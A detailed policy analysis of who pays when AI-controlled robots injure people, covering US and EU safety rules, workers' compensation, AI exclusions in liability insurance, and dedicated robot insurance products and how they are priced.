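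In its manual, OSHA tells inspectors to get the risk assessment, check that nobody has disabled the safeguards, and find out whether staff have been trained, including people who only pass through the robot's area. The manual, which still refers to the 2012 version of R15.06, is not a rule, but Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a law firm's summary, warns that the agency may use it to support a citation. In practice, inspectors expect to see a cage, so a robot without a fence will attract attention, according to Control Design, a trade magazine. But OSHA can visit only a small share of workplaces in any year, and many inspections follow a complaint or a serious injury.

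OSHA's fines are small compared with the cost of a serious injury. J. J. Keller's *OSHA penalty amounts won’t increase in 2026* (2026) lists a maximum of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. The maximum fine for one serious violation would add about half a percent to the cost of a $3 million injury. OSHA can cite several violations at once, and a citation is useful evidence in a lawsuit, but the fine alone gives a warehouse little reason to buy a safer robot.

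### The rules in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) requires the manufacturer to assess a machine's risks, meet a list of essential safety requirements and declare that the machine complies before it is sold. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment. Some guides still give 14 January, the date before the text was corrected.

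Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A similar category covers machines with such systems built in. The wording is unclear on whether a model that stops learning before the sale counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025) thinks most machine-learning components will count, because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek sells certification, so it benefits from a broad reading, but its argument is reasonable because a frozen model is no easier to inspect than one that is still learning.

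On either reading, the category covers only machine learning that performs a safety function. A VLA that controls a crate-carrying robot inside a conventional safety layer can therefore avoid assessment by an outside body, but a trained person detector like Digit 5's probably needs it. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so it may be among the first companies to learn whether such a detector must be assessed.

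The regulation also says that control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The maker of a general-purpose robot can define the space with a virtual fence, but would struggle to define the task if the robot is meant to do "any household chore". Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety decisions, and a missing record could trigger the presumption of defect.

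The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) also helps settle when a model update counts as a substantial modification, which can bring an older robot under the new liability rules. An update counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and if it creates a hazard or increases a risk enough that the machine needs new guards that alter its safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. A routine VLA update from the manufacturer would rarely meet all these conditions.

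The AI Act's high-risk rules would also have applied directly to AI used as a safety component in robots that need outside assessment. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of those rules don't apply directly. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These are to cover matters such as risk management, logs, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

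*AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises the deal as a rollback of safeguards. The date for high-risk AI is 2028 for both machinery and other products, so machinery isn't at a disadvantage on timing. The risk is that the Commission will write weaker requirements, and EUROGIP likewise thinks the effect will depend on the text. Incident reporting is the part to watch because it could produce the first official record of injuries involving AI in robots, though perhaps only where the AI performs a safety function.

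### Who pays an injured employee?

If the crate in the warehouse example hits an American employee, workers' compensation pays first. This is no-fault insurance that nearly every state requires most employers to carry. The employee does not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. In return, the employee usually cannot sue the employer, except in narrow cases such as deliberate harm.

Workers' compensation covers medical care and part of lost wages, often two thirds up to a cap, but not pain and suffering. Suppose the $3 million injury consists of $700,000 in medical costs, $900,000 in lost wages and $1.4 million for pain and lasting disability. The insurer would pay $700,000 for medical care and $600,000 for lost wages, leaving the employee $1.7 million short.

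The employee can try to recover the rest from the robot maker, because the bar protects only the employer. If the suit succeeds in full, the maker pays $3 million. The compensation insurer normally takes back its $1.3 million from that sum, and the employee keeps the other $1.7 million, before legal fees. The insurer therefore also benefits from a suit, and many states let it sue if the employee does not. Probably nobody will sue over a broken finger that costs $15,000. The insurer then bears the cost and passes it on to the warehouse through its premiums, which partly reflect past injuries.

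The warehouse may share the blame, perhaps because it let people walk through the aisle while the robot worked. If a jury puts 30% of the fault on the warehouse, some states reduce the maker's bill from $3 million to $2.1 million, and the employee loses the other $900,000. In other states the maker pays the full $3 million and usually cannot make the warehouse contribute unless the warehouse agreed to do so in a contract, such as the robot's lease.

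A visiting delivery driver is in a stronger position because the warehouse is not the driver's employer, so the driver can sue both the warehouse and the maker. If the driver has an employer, that employer's workers' compensation pays first. Against the warehouse, the driver has to prove negligence, and the new user part of R15.06 could help show what a careful business would have done. With the same 30:70 split, the warehouse would owe $900,000 and the maker $2.1 million. Agency workers, who are common in warehouses, usually count as the warehouse's employees for this purpose and cannot sue it.

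Other countries divide the cost of an injury differently. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays the injured employee, who generally cannot sue the employer. The insurer can take over the employee's claim against the manufacturer. In Great Britain, employees can sue their employers, which must carry insurance for such claims. An employer can be liable for defective equipment even when the manufacturer was at fault, and then has to recover the money from the manufacturer.

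### Which duties reach the model developer?

Very few workplace safety rules apply to the developer of a robot's foundation model. OSHA regulates employers, and the robot safety standard R15.06 has parts for makers, integrators and users but none for model developers. Workers' compensation places no duty on the developer either, although an injured employee may name the developer in a suit against the robot's maker.

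The Machinery Regulation applies to a developer only if it makes the machine or sells a safety component, which can be software alone. A company that sold a person detector as a safety device would have to show that the detector complied, but a company that licenses a vision-language-action (VLA) model and prohibits safety-critical use would probably have no such duty. This gives frontier developers a reason to avoid safety functions, even though they may be best able to build a good person detector.

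The AI Act imposes duties directly on developers of general-purpose models. According to Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), these duties have applied since August 2025 and cover models inside robots. Developers must provide documentation, and those with the most advanced models must also address systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm. A planner built on a frontier language model very likely falls under these rules, but a VLA that only outputs movements may not be general enough to qualify. The documentation could help a robot maker with its risk assessment, but the Act does not require the developer to show that the model will keep a crate away from a person's head.

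## Will ordinary business insurance pay?

Under the 30:70 split from the previous section, the warehouse owes $900,000 of the delivery driver's $3 million and the robot maker owes the rest. Both companies will ask their insurers to pay. In December 2026 the insurers will probably have to, mostly because their policies don't mention AI. But many American insurers now have permission to add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy.

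### What each policy covers

A business usually holds several policies, each for a different kind of loss. Madhok, an analyst at the insurance broker Willis, expects most accidents with AI-driven machines to fall under these existing policies, although the boundaries between them are blurring. In the warehouse example they would typically work like this:

| Policy | Who holds it | What it could pay for | Where it usually stops |
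|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Warehouse | The driver's injury and broken phone | Injured employees, the leased robot, the warehouse's own stock |
| Workers' compensation | Warehouse | An injured employee's medical care and part of lost wages | Injuries to outsiders |
| Product liability | Robot maker | Injuries and damage from a defective robot | Repairing or recalling the robot |
| Professional liability | Integrator or model developer | A customer's financial loss from faulty work or software | Bodily injury |
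| Cyber | Any of them | The response to a hack, lost data | Most bodily injury, often physical damage |
| Property | Warehouse | Its own stock and conveyors | Injuries, often damage caused by a hack |

The general liability policy normally pays for the warehouse's lawyers as well as the driver's compensation. The injury probably counts as an accident, despite the warning in PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* that a robot's mistake may not fit a policy's definition of one. The model computed the swing, but courts usually look at what the policyholder intended, and nobody at the warehouse expected or intended to hurt anyone.

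Andrew Hill of WTW, the parent company of Willis, says in Garlick's *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves* that some policies pay only if a human was responsible for the act. A warehouse with such a policy could name the supervisor who gave the robot its instruction, but it would have nobody to name if the robot had been working through a list of jobs by itself.

A general liability policy with a $1 million limit would cover the warehouse's $900,000. If the jury had blamed the warehouse alone, the other $2 million would have to come from an umbrella or excess policy, which starts paying once the first policy reaches its limit.

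If the warehouse stops using its robots for two weeks after the accident while the maker investigates, it loses business, and possibly nobody would pay for that loss. Cover for lost income usually comes with the property policy and requires physical damage to the warehouse's own property, and a crate that hits a driver does not damage the building.

The model developer could face a different gap in coverage. PYMNTS cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that product liability insurance may cover injuries from an AI failure only where the law treats the software as a product. Where it doesn't, the driver could still sue the developer for negligence, and the developer's professional liability policy might exclude bodily injury.

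### Why the cause matters

If the crate misses the driver and smashes $200,000 of the warehouse's own stock, the insurance coverage may depend on what made the arm swing.

If the faulty update caused the swing, the property policy probably pays for the stock, but not for fixing the model. If a hacker took control of the robot, the property policy may exclude the loss because a cyberattack caused it, while the cyber policy excludes it because the damage was physical. The warehouse would then bear the whole $200,000. Hill gives this as an example of a gap that brokers should look for. According to *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026), the Lloyd's insurance market has required property policies since 2020 to state whether they cover damage from cyber causes, so a warehouse insured there can find out in advance whether its policy does.

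A third company, the integrator, becomes involved if it configured the robot wrongly. If it set the speed limit too high, for example, the property insurer would pay for the stock and could then try to recover the money from the integrator. The integrator may find that its general liability policy excludes professional mistakes and its professional policy excludes physical damage.

If the hacked robot hits the driver instead, the cyber policy probably won't pay for a broken leg. Hinton reports WTW's observation that bodily injury cover in these policies is usually limited to mental anguish and emotional distress.

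Somebody therefore has to establish the cause before the right insurer will pay. Yoav Levy, whose company Upstream monitors connected vehicles and is expanding into robots, told Hinton that this requires continuous monitoring. He sells such monitoring, but a robot that saves its instructions, model version and network traffic would clearly make the claim easier to settle. When the records are inconclusive, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. American courts generally require the policyholder to prove that the policy covers the loss, and the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. If nobody can tell whether a hacker or the update moved the arm, the property insurer should fail to prove that its cyber exclusion applies. The warehouse may still wait a long time to be paid while the two insurers argue.

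### Silent cover

Most of the protection described so far is silent cover, where a policy covers AI losses only because it does not mention AI, so no one has priced those losses. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers have traditionally dealt with AI this way. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers were still silent on AI in September.

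The premium may bear no relation to the risk. Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", as quoted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. By the rough estimates given earlier, injuries might cost $600 to $60,000 per robot per year. If a customer leases ten humanoids halfway through the year, its insurer may have taken on $6,000 to $600,000 of expected annual losses without charging for them.

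Businesses may not realise how fragile this cover is. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, report a survey of 600 people who influence insurance decisions at companies in six countries. They wrote it for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their policies already covered risks from generative AI. Many were probably right, but an insurer can end silent cover at the next renewal, typically within a year. (General liability policies usually cover accidents that happen during the policy period even if the lawsuit comes later, so a new exclusion in 2027 should not affect an injury from 2026.)

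### The standard exclusions

Many American insurers use forms written by the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. It shares the abbreviation ISO with the international standards body but has no connection to it. Since January 2026, it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, from a general liability policy.
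- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so it would not affect the driver's claim.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate product liability cover.

With the first exclusion, the warehouse would still have insurance for wet floors and falling shelves. The third, ISO's one-page *Exclusion* (2025), could be much worse for a robot maker. If every robot it sells runs on a foundation model, the form could remove most of the coverage the maker bought the policy for. Neither form changes what the warehouse or the maker owes the driver. They would have to pay it themselves, and a young robot company may not have $2.1 million.

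The exclusions apply to injuries "arising out of" generative AI. Many state courts read that phrase to require only some causal connection, so the exclusions could apply to the crate accident even if a badly placed shelf also contributed. In California, a liability policy can still pay when a separate, covered act of carelessness helped cause the injury, and the warehouse could argue that letting people walk through the aisle was such an act. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) anticipates disputes over the new exclusions.

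The driver's lawyer has a reason to help the warehouse keep its insurance coverage, because an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay. The lawyer can make it harder for the insurer to refuse to defend the case by focusing the complaint on careless supervision and barely mentioning the model.

### Is a robot's movement a "response"?

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". They list text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the list is not exhaustive. A planner that writes out the steps of a job easily fits this definition, as does a general model like GPT-6 Astra when it controls a robot directly. It is harder to say whether the definition covers a VLA whose only output is a series of movement commands.

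An insurer would argue that such a model has learned from data and that a movement is its response to an instruction. The definition also depends on what the model can create, so a VLA that can still answer a question in words, as the model it was built from could, might qualify even if the accident involved no words. The exclusion mentions bodily injury, so its drafters must have been thinking about more than copyright and defamation.

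The warehouse could reply that every example on the list is media or code, and a set of target angles for a robot's elbow is neither. If any output counts as a "response", the definition covers practically every trained model, even a simple one that stops a conveyor when it detects a hand, and the word "generative" is redundant. The mention of bodily injury does not establish that the exclusion covers robots, because a chatbot can also injure people by giving bad medical advice. An insurer that wanted to exclude robots could have written "physical actions".

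The insurer has the better argument on the literal wording. But American courts read exclusions narrowly and, when two readings are reasonable, generally choose the one that favours the policyholder. An accident caused by a VLA that only outputs movements therefore has a fair chance of falling outside the exclusion, while one that began with a language-based planner probably falls inside it. In the warehouse example, coverage could depend on whether the planner or the VLA misread the instruction.

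No leading case had tested these exclusions by July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Some insurers are already filing definitions that also include autonomous agents, as the insurance agents' association Big “I” describes in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. That wording fits a robot that plans and carries out a job much better than a list of media does.

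### Berkley's broader wording

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much wider exclusion, for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke it if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. Berkley's definition of AI, which resembles one from the OECD, would certainly cover a VLA, and Reuters (2025) notes that it might even cover a statistical model.

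However, Berkley intended this clause for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans, as National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* explains. The clause would not affect the warehouse's general liability policy, so the narrower ISO wording matters far more for the injured driver. But it could leave the integrator without professional cover, or the maker's directors without protection if shareholders sued them after a recall.

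### How many policies exclude AI?

In most cases, an insurer has to file new wording with state regulators. By April 2026, regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, cited by CSIS. Big “I” reports a much lower approval rate, using data from the company Insuraviews. Of the filings Insuraviews looked at between January and 21 April, regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected under 1%.

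The two sources may have counted different filings, and many in the second group were probably still waiting for a decision. Regulators allowed nearly all of those with a clear decision. When they objected, it was usually because the wording was too broad, failed to define generative AI properly or conflicted with a state AI law.

Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, filed one and said it had no current plans to use it, according to CSIS. Big “I” compares such an exclusion to a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters can apply to only some customers.

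There is no good count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 "generative AI exclusion records in force" in August, but a record need not correspond to one customer's policy. By September, the exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Hill calls AI exclusions relatively uncommon, though he works in London and may have a different market in mind. Millions of American businesses have liability insurance, so even several thousand policies would be a small share, and most warehouses probably still have silent cover.

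The umbrella policy is the first to check. Insurers filed about 40% of their generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, according to Big “I”. If the warehouse were liable for the full $3 million and only its umbrella policy had the exclusion, the general liability insurer would pay $1 million and the warehouse would have to pay the other $2 million.

Competition may slow the spread of these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. John Doyle, who runs the large broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have an interest in saying this because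 their clients want cover, but those clients can also switch insurers. A few insurers already sell policies written for robots.

### Did the exclusions change the Geneva Association's picture?

The Geneva Association's October 2025 report includes a table of which policies cover which AI losses. CSIS reads it as showing that coverage for bodily injury and physical damage from AI defects was still available under product and general liability policies. CSIS also counts 90 of the table's 112 combinations of loss and policy as excluded, and presents this as showing where insurers are pulling back from covering AI.

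That second reading overstates what the table shows. Jia and colleagues adapted the table from a 2023 fact sheet by the broker Aon, so it cannot reflect exclusions that took effect in 2026. Many of the empty combinations are also normal. For example, businesses don't buy general liability policies to cover patent infringement.

The table is a better guide to the period before the exclusions, when a business could generally expect its policies to cover an injury caused by AI. An American insurer can now remove that cover with a short standard form. Most do not seem to have done so yet, so cover still seems to be generally available, but a business can be less sure of keeping it.

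### Why insurers hesitate

Jia and colleagues also judge generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk, which the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. They find that it fails three: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry (the customer knows more about the risk than the insurer does). One of CSIS's two accounts of this result wrongly lists loss frequency instead of average loss. Jia and colleagues consider frequency hard to estimate today but expect enough claims in the medium term.

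CSIS illustrates the problem with average losses by comparing a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars with a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. For injuries, insurers have decades of claims data, and a crushed foot costs about the same whether a robot or a forklift dropped the crate. But they have no reliable record of how often general-purpose robots injure people. Compared with the Geneva Association's verdict, robots therefore look easier to insure on average loss but harder on frequency.

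The warehouse knows how many people use the aisle and whether somebody has switched off a safeguard, but its insurer usually doesn't. Businesses that have had several near misses may be the keenest to buy cover (adverse selection). The Geneva Association's survey similarly found stronger demand for insurance among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures. Once insured, a warehouse may also spend less on keeping people away from the robot (moral hazard).

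Asking the warehouse more questions would be of limited help, because it doesn't know what changed in the overnight update either. The robot's maker may know a little, and the model developer knows the most. PYMNTS also notes that software versions and operating limits can change after an insurer has written the policy, so even a thorough inspection may soon be out of date.

The third problem is accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robots, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $3 million injury. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects one a year and would see six or more in only about one year in 1,700, so $15 million would cover its claims in almost any year. Suppose instead that the only danger is a bad update that arrives once a century on average and causes 100 such injuries.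 The average cost is still $3 million a year, but a year with a bad update costs $300 million.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS compares the danger to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, normally spread losses across unrelated customers, but customers that run the same model can all suffer losses from the same mistake.

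With robots, this is still mostly a future danger, and Madhok calls such scenarios speculative. Few workplaces use the same robot model so far. A wrong movement injures somebody only if a person is within reach, and a maker can withdraw a bad update after the first accident. A hacker who took over a whole fleet could cause many accidents at once, before the maker had time to respond. The risk would also grow if general models like GPT-6 Astra replaced specialised robot models, because the same flaw could then lead to injury claims from warehouses and financial claims from offices.

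A shared cause can also leave injured people with less insurance to claim against. Liability policies usually have a limit for each "occurrence", and many American courts count occurrences by their cause. If a court treated a faulty update as one occurrence, and the maker's limit was $10 million, 20 people with claims of $3 million each would share $10 million of insurance, and the maker would have to pay the remaining $50 million itself.

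## What insurance is sold for robots, and how is it priced?

Businesses in at least Japan, China and the United States can buy policies written for robots instead of depending on silent cover, and British households recently gained the same option. Most of these policies cover damage to the robot as well as harm to other people. That makes sense, because a humanoid that falls over usually damages itself and only occasionally hurts somebody.

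### Policies in Japan, Britain and the United States

In November 2026, Japan's largest property and casualty insurer, Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire, began selling a policy for businesses whose robots work independently (Ziegler, *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*, 2026). It pays for repairs, for injuries to outsiders and damage to their property, and for the wages of replacement workers or the rent of a substitute robot (PYMNTS, *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, 2026). The premium is about 20% higher than for conventional industrial cover. The insurer wants to make companies less hesitant to start using such robots, according to a Korean article that draws on the Asahi newspaper (이, *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*, 2026).

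In the warehouse example, this policy could pay for the driver's injury, a broken robot arm and the temporary staff who carry crates during the repair. Covering all of these losses would normally take several policies.

Japan had an earlier, narrower insurance policy for robots. あいおいニッセイ同和損保's *「自動運転ロボット専用保険プラン」の販売を開始* (2023) announced a plan for autonomous delivery robots. The insurer, called Aioi Nissay Dowa in English, developed the plan with the robot maker ZMP. Japanese traffic law had classed these robots with mopeds, so motor insurance covered their trials. From April 2023 the law applied much the same rules to them as to pedestrians, and they needed a new kind of insurance.

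The British policy is for homes. Tokio Marine HCC International, a sister company of the Japanese insurer, launched it with the broker Adrian Flux in October 2026. The policy covers theft of the robot and damage to it, sudden damage that the robot does to the home or belongings, and the owner's personal liability if the robot injures someone or damages their property. It also provides emergency recovery or "safe disablement" after a malfunction (Simms, 2026, *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover*).

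Liability cover normally pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If the robot hurts a guest because its model made a mistake, and the owner wasn't careless, the owner may owe nothing. The guest would then have to claim against the robot maker and face the difficulties in British law described earlier. Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) expects domestic humanoids to reach British households only from 2027, so the insurer can have learned very little from claims.

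In the United States, Axis Insurance has a programme for companies that make or deploy autonomous robots. According to PYMNTS, it fills several gaps in ordinary policies. It covers physical damage caused by a hacker who takes over a robot's controls, and lost production when a software update or a failed sensor takes a robot offline, even if nothing is physically damaged. It also covers the claim if someone is injured in an accident caused by another company's faulty component and sues the company that built it into the robot.

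Axis covers injuries caused by failures of "AI navigation or perception". The crate accident may not fit that description neatly, because the robot could have detected the driver and the aisle correctly and still misinterpreted the supervisor's instruction. A careful buyer would ask the insurer to add errors of interpretation and planning to the wording.

Koop Technologies, an American company specialising in insurance for robotics and autonomous vehicles, combines general liability with cover for professional errors, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Autonomous Vehicle Insurtech Koop Technologies Launches Industry-First Robotics Errors & Omissions Insurance*. This could close the gap in cover described earlier for an integrator that sets a robot's speed limit too high.

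### Chinese policies

Chinese insurers began launching dedicated products for humanoids in September 2025. In November, a business incubator at Huazhong University of Science and Technology bought the first such policy in Hubei province, for two 60 kg humanoids that students and small firms would share. EHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* reports that the incubator paid about 5,000 yuan ($707) per robot for a year, with a maximum payout of 500,000 yuan. The insurer was PICC, a large state-controlled company. The policy covers harm to third parties and damage to the robots from causes that include falls, collisions, fire, electrical faults, cyber incidents and "abnormal operation".

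That premium looks low, because a single repair to a humanoid costs between 30,000 and 300,000 yuan. If PICC spent the whole premium on repairs, it could pay for one minor repair a year for every six robots, or one major repair for every 60, with nothing left for injured people. The incubator's chairman expects frequent testing to make falls and collisions more likely. The policy may have a large deductible (the first part of each loss, which the customer pays), or PICC may be accepting a loss to enter the market and collect data.

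Another PICC policy, sold in Suzhou in the same month, covers delivery robots for up to 1 million yuan of liability to third parties. *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, 2025) calls it the first of its kind in Jiangsu province. At the exchange rate above, the limit is about $141,000, less than 5% of a $3 million injury claim. Chinese courts may award less than American ones, but damages for a severe injury could still exceed the limit.

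China Pacific Property Insurance (CPIC) sells cover by the day, week or month, which suits short rentals, such as when a shop might hire a humanoid for a weekend. The policy covers both damage to the robot and liability to others, from the factory through sale and lease to everyday use. It appears to be the product that Madhok's *Insuring physical AI* calls "Ji Zhi Bao", which also covers short periods of testing. A third insurer, Ping An, sells cover for research, production and operation, and packages insurance with loans and help in going public.

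The policies differ on what counts as an accident. According to Zhang, CPIC covers "abnormal operation", while PICC covers system crashes caused by cyberattacks or faulty algorithms but excludes "intentional malicious manipulation". PICC would presumably pay for the damage if a hacker made a robot freeze, but the exclusion might apply if the hacker made it hit somebody.

Insurers also struggle to establish who caused an accident, and some have formed joint assessment teams with robot makers. In Hangzhou's Binjiang district, an industry alliance has written standard contracts between insurers and robotics firms that make the manufacturer responsible for technical defects and the user responsible for improper operation. The contracts have no separate category for outside model developers, so a developer's mistakes would presumably count as the manufacturer's technical defects.

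Two Chinese academics doubt that prices reflect the risk yet. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Zhang that premiums are "artificially low" because insurers take too little account of how often a robot works. Wang Guojun, an insurance professor in Beijing, says in EHangzhou's article that insurers do not even have adequate figures for how often accidents happen, how large the losses are or what repairs cost. A manager at a robotics company told Zhang about one robot that broke its leg while dancing and another that walked into somebody, but insurers cannot calculate a rate from a few incidents like these.

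### Using insurance to speed up adoption

The Chinese government has a reason to welcome cheap insurance, since it could encourage people to use robots. The China Youth Daily article *智能机器人“上岗” 风险该由谁来担* (2026) says potential customers don't dare to use the robots, worry about breaking them and could not afford the compensation. Insurance replaces an unknown and possibly ruinous cost with a fixed one. The incubator's chairman expects it to increase the use of his robots.

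On 2 March 2026, four Chinese national bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for technology. According to CSIS, the guidelines name embodied intelligence as a priority sector, alongside AI, chips and nuclear fusion. They call for specialised insurance products and a national system of risk reserves, which is money set aside for unusually heavy losses. The first pilots are planned for the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south.

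CSIS also reports that premiums for technology insurance in China grew by roughly 44% in 2025, compared with about 7.4% for the industry as a whole. That growth came before the guidelines and covers all technology, so it is weak evidence about robot insurance.

The reserves could help with accumulation risk, which private insurers find hardest to bear, but they could also weaken the incentive for safety. If a state-backed reserve would absorb most of the loss from a bad model update, an insurer has less reason to ask how the maker tests updates, and a maker with poor testing might pay the same premium as a careful one. The effect on safety depends largely on how much of each loss the insurer has to pay before the reserve contributes.

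### Specialist AI insurers

A separate group of insurers specialises in AI. Most of their cover is for financial losses caused by software, so a robot maker could buy one of these policies and still be uninsured if its robot breaks someone's leg.

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays if an AI performs worse than a target the insurer and the customer have agreed on, such as an error rate for one particular use. A policy for the warehouse might set a target of 99% of crates on the right shelf. It would pay if the rate fell to 98%, even if nobody was hurt, but would pay nothing if the robot placed 99.5% correctly and one of the failures put the driver in hospital.

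Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, offers limits of up to $25 million per customer. The policies mainly cover inaccurate output, underperformance and breaches of regulations, but FF News also lists damage to third-party property caused by AI-enabled automation. The property coverage might include a crate of somebody else's goods, but it would not include the driver's injury.

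The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage, and its best-known customer is ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. According to CSIS, the policy covers AI agents that meet AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Even if the policy covers some bodily injury, the standard was designed for software, so passing it would not show that a robot can carry a crate safely past a person.

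Relm Insurance's policy is the clearest exception, because it expressly covers bodily injury and property damage caused by failures of AI systems. *Relm’s PONTAAI Solution* gives the example of a medical device that makes a wrong diagnosis. Such a policy could be valuable to a model developer whose professional liability insurance excludes bodily injury. However, PYMNTS points out that neither Relm's product nor the Axis programme covers the whole chain of hardware maker, software developer and operator.

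### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer starts with the claims it expects to pay, which are the expected number of injuries (frequency) multiplied by their average cost (severity). It adds a margin in case the estimate is wrong or the year is unlucky. Finally, it has to cover its own costs and profit, which insurers often treat as a share of the premium:

Premium = (frequency × severity + margin) ÷ (1 − share for costs and profit)

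Consider a policy that covers only injuries caused by a fleet of 1,000 humanoids, with these invented but plausible assumptions:

- Each robot works 2,000 hours a year, so the fleet works 2 million hours.
- The robots injure one person per 100,000 hours, or 20 people a year.
- Of every 100 injuries, 98 cost $15,000, like the broken finger in an earlier example, and two cost $3 million. The average is about $75,000.
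- The margin is 40% of expected claims, and costs and profit take 30% of the premium.

Expected claims are then 20 × $75,000 = $1.5 million a year, or $1,500 per robot. The margin raises this to $2,100. Dividing by 0.7 gives a premium of $3,000 per robot, or $3 million for the fleet.

The injury rate is by far the weakest of these assumptions, since nobody has measured it for such robots. If the true rate could be ten times lower or ten times higher than the estimate, the premium moves with it:

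| Injuries per year in the fleet | Expected claims per robot | Premium per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $150 | $300 |
| 20 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| 200 | $15,000 | $30,000 |

If the true rate is the highest one, an insurer that charges $3,000 collects $3 million and pays out $15 million. If it charges $30,000 to be safe, its customers will probably leave for a competitor.

The insurer can't just use the middle row either. If the three rates are equally likely, the average is 74 injuries a year, not the middle row's 20, because the highest rate raises the average far more than the lowest reduces it. The premium based on that average is $11,100 per robot, so uncertainty about the rate nearly quadruples the price even before the insurer adds anything to its margin.

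Tokio Marine's surcharge of about 20% doesn't show how much more dangerous the insurer thinks these robots are, because it applies to a policy that also pays for repairs and replacement workers. If liability made up a tenth of the conventional premium, for example, tripling that part alone would raise the total by 20%.

Low limits also keep premiums down. In the middle row, the fleet causes a $3 million injury only about once every two and a half years, but those injuries account for 80% of expected claims. A limit of $1 million per injury would cut the insurer's expected claims by more than half, and a limit of 1 million yuan, as in Suzhou, would cut them by over three quarters. The customer or the injured person would bear the cost above the limit.

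Within a few months, the insurer could tell whether its fleet was likely to have two, 20 or 200 injuries a year. Learning about the severe injuries, which determine most of the cost, would take much longer, and by then the robots might be running a new model. Even at the highest rate, there would be only about four severe injuries a year, so the fleet would have a 37% chance of going three months without one.

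### Does the premium depend on the model?

In this example, a model that caused half as many injuries of every kind would save the insurer $750 per robot in expected claims. If the insurer knew this and lowered its price in proportion, the premium would fall from $3,000 to $1,500. The fleet's owner would then save $1.5 million a year, which would be a substantial reason to choose the safer model.

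None of the robot policies has a published price that depends on which foundation model the robot runs, which version it is or how it performed in safety tests. The published details concern the robot's value, the kind of work, the length of cover and the limits. If Wang Peng is right, some Chinese premiums barely reflect how many hours the robot works, which is much easier to measure than the quality of its model. Underwriters can ask about the model privately, and Madhok reports that insurers increasingly ask about AI use and controls in their application forms. Good answers may earn better terms, but a customer that gets better terms for supervising its robots well would get them whichever model the robots run.

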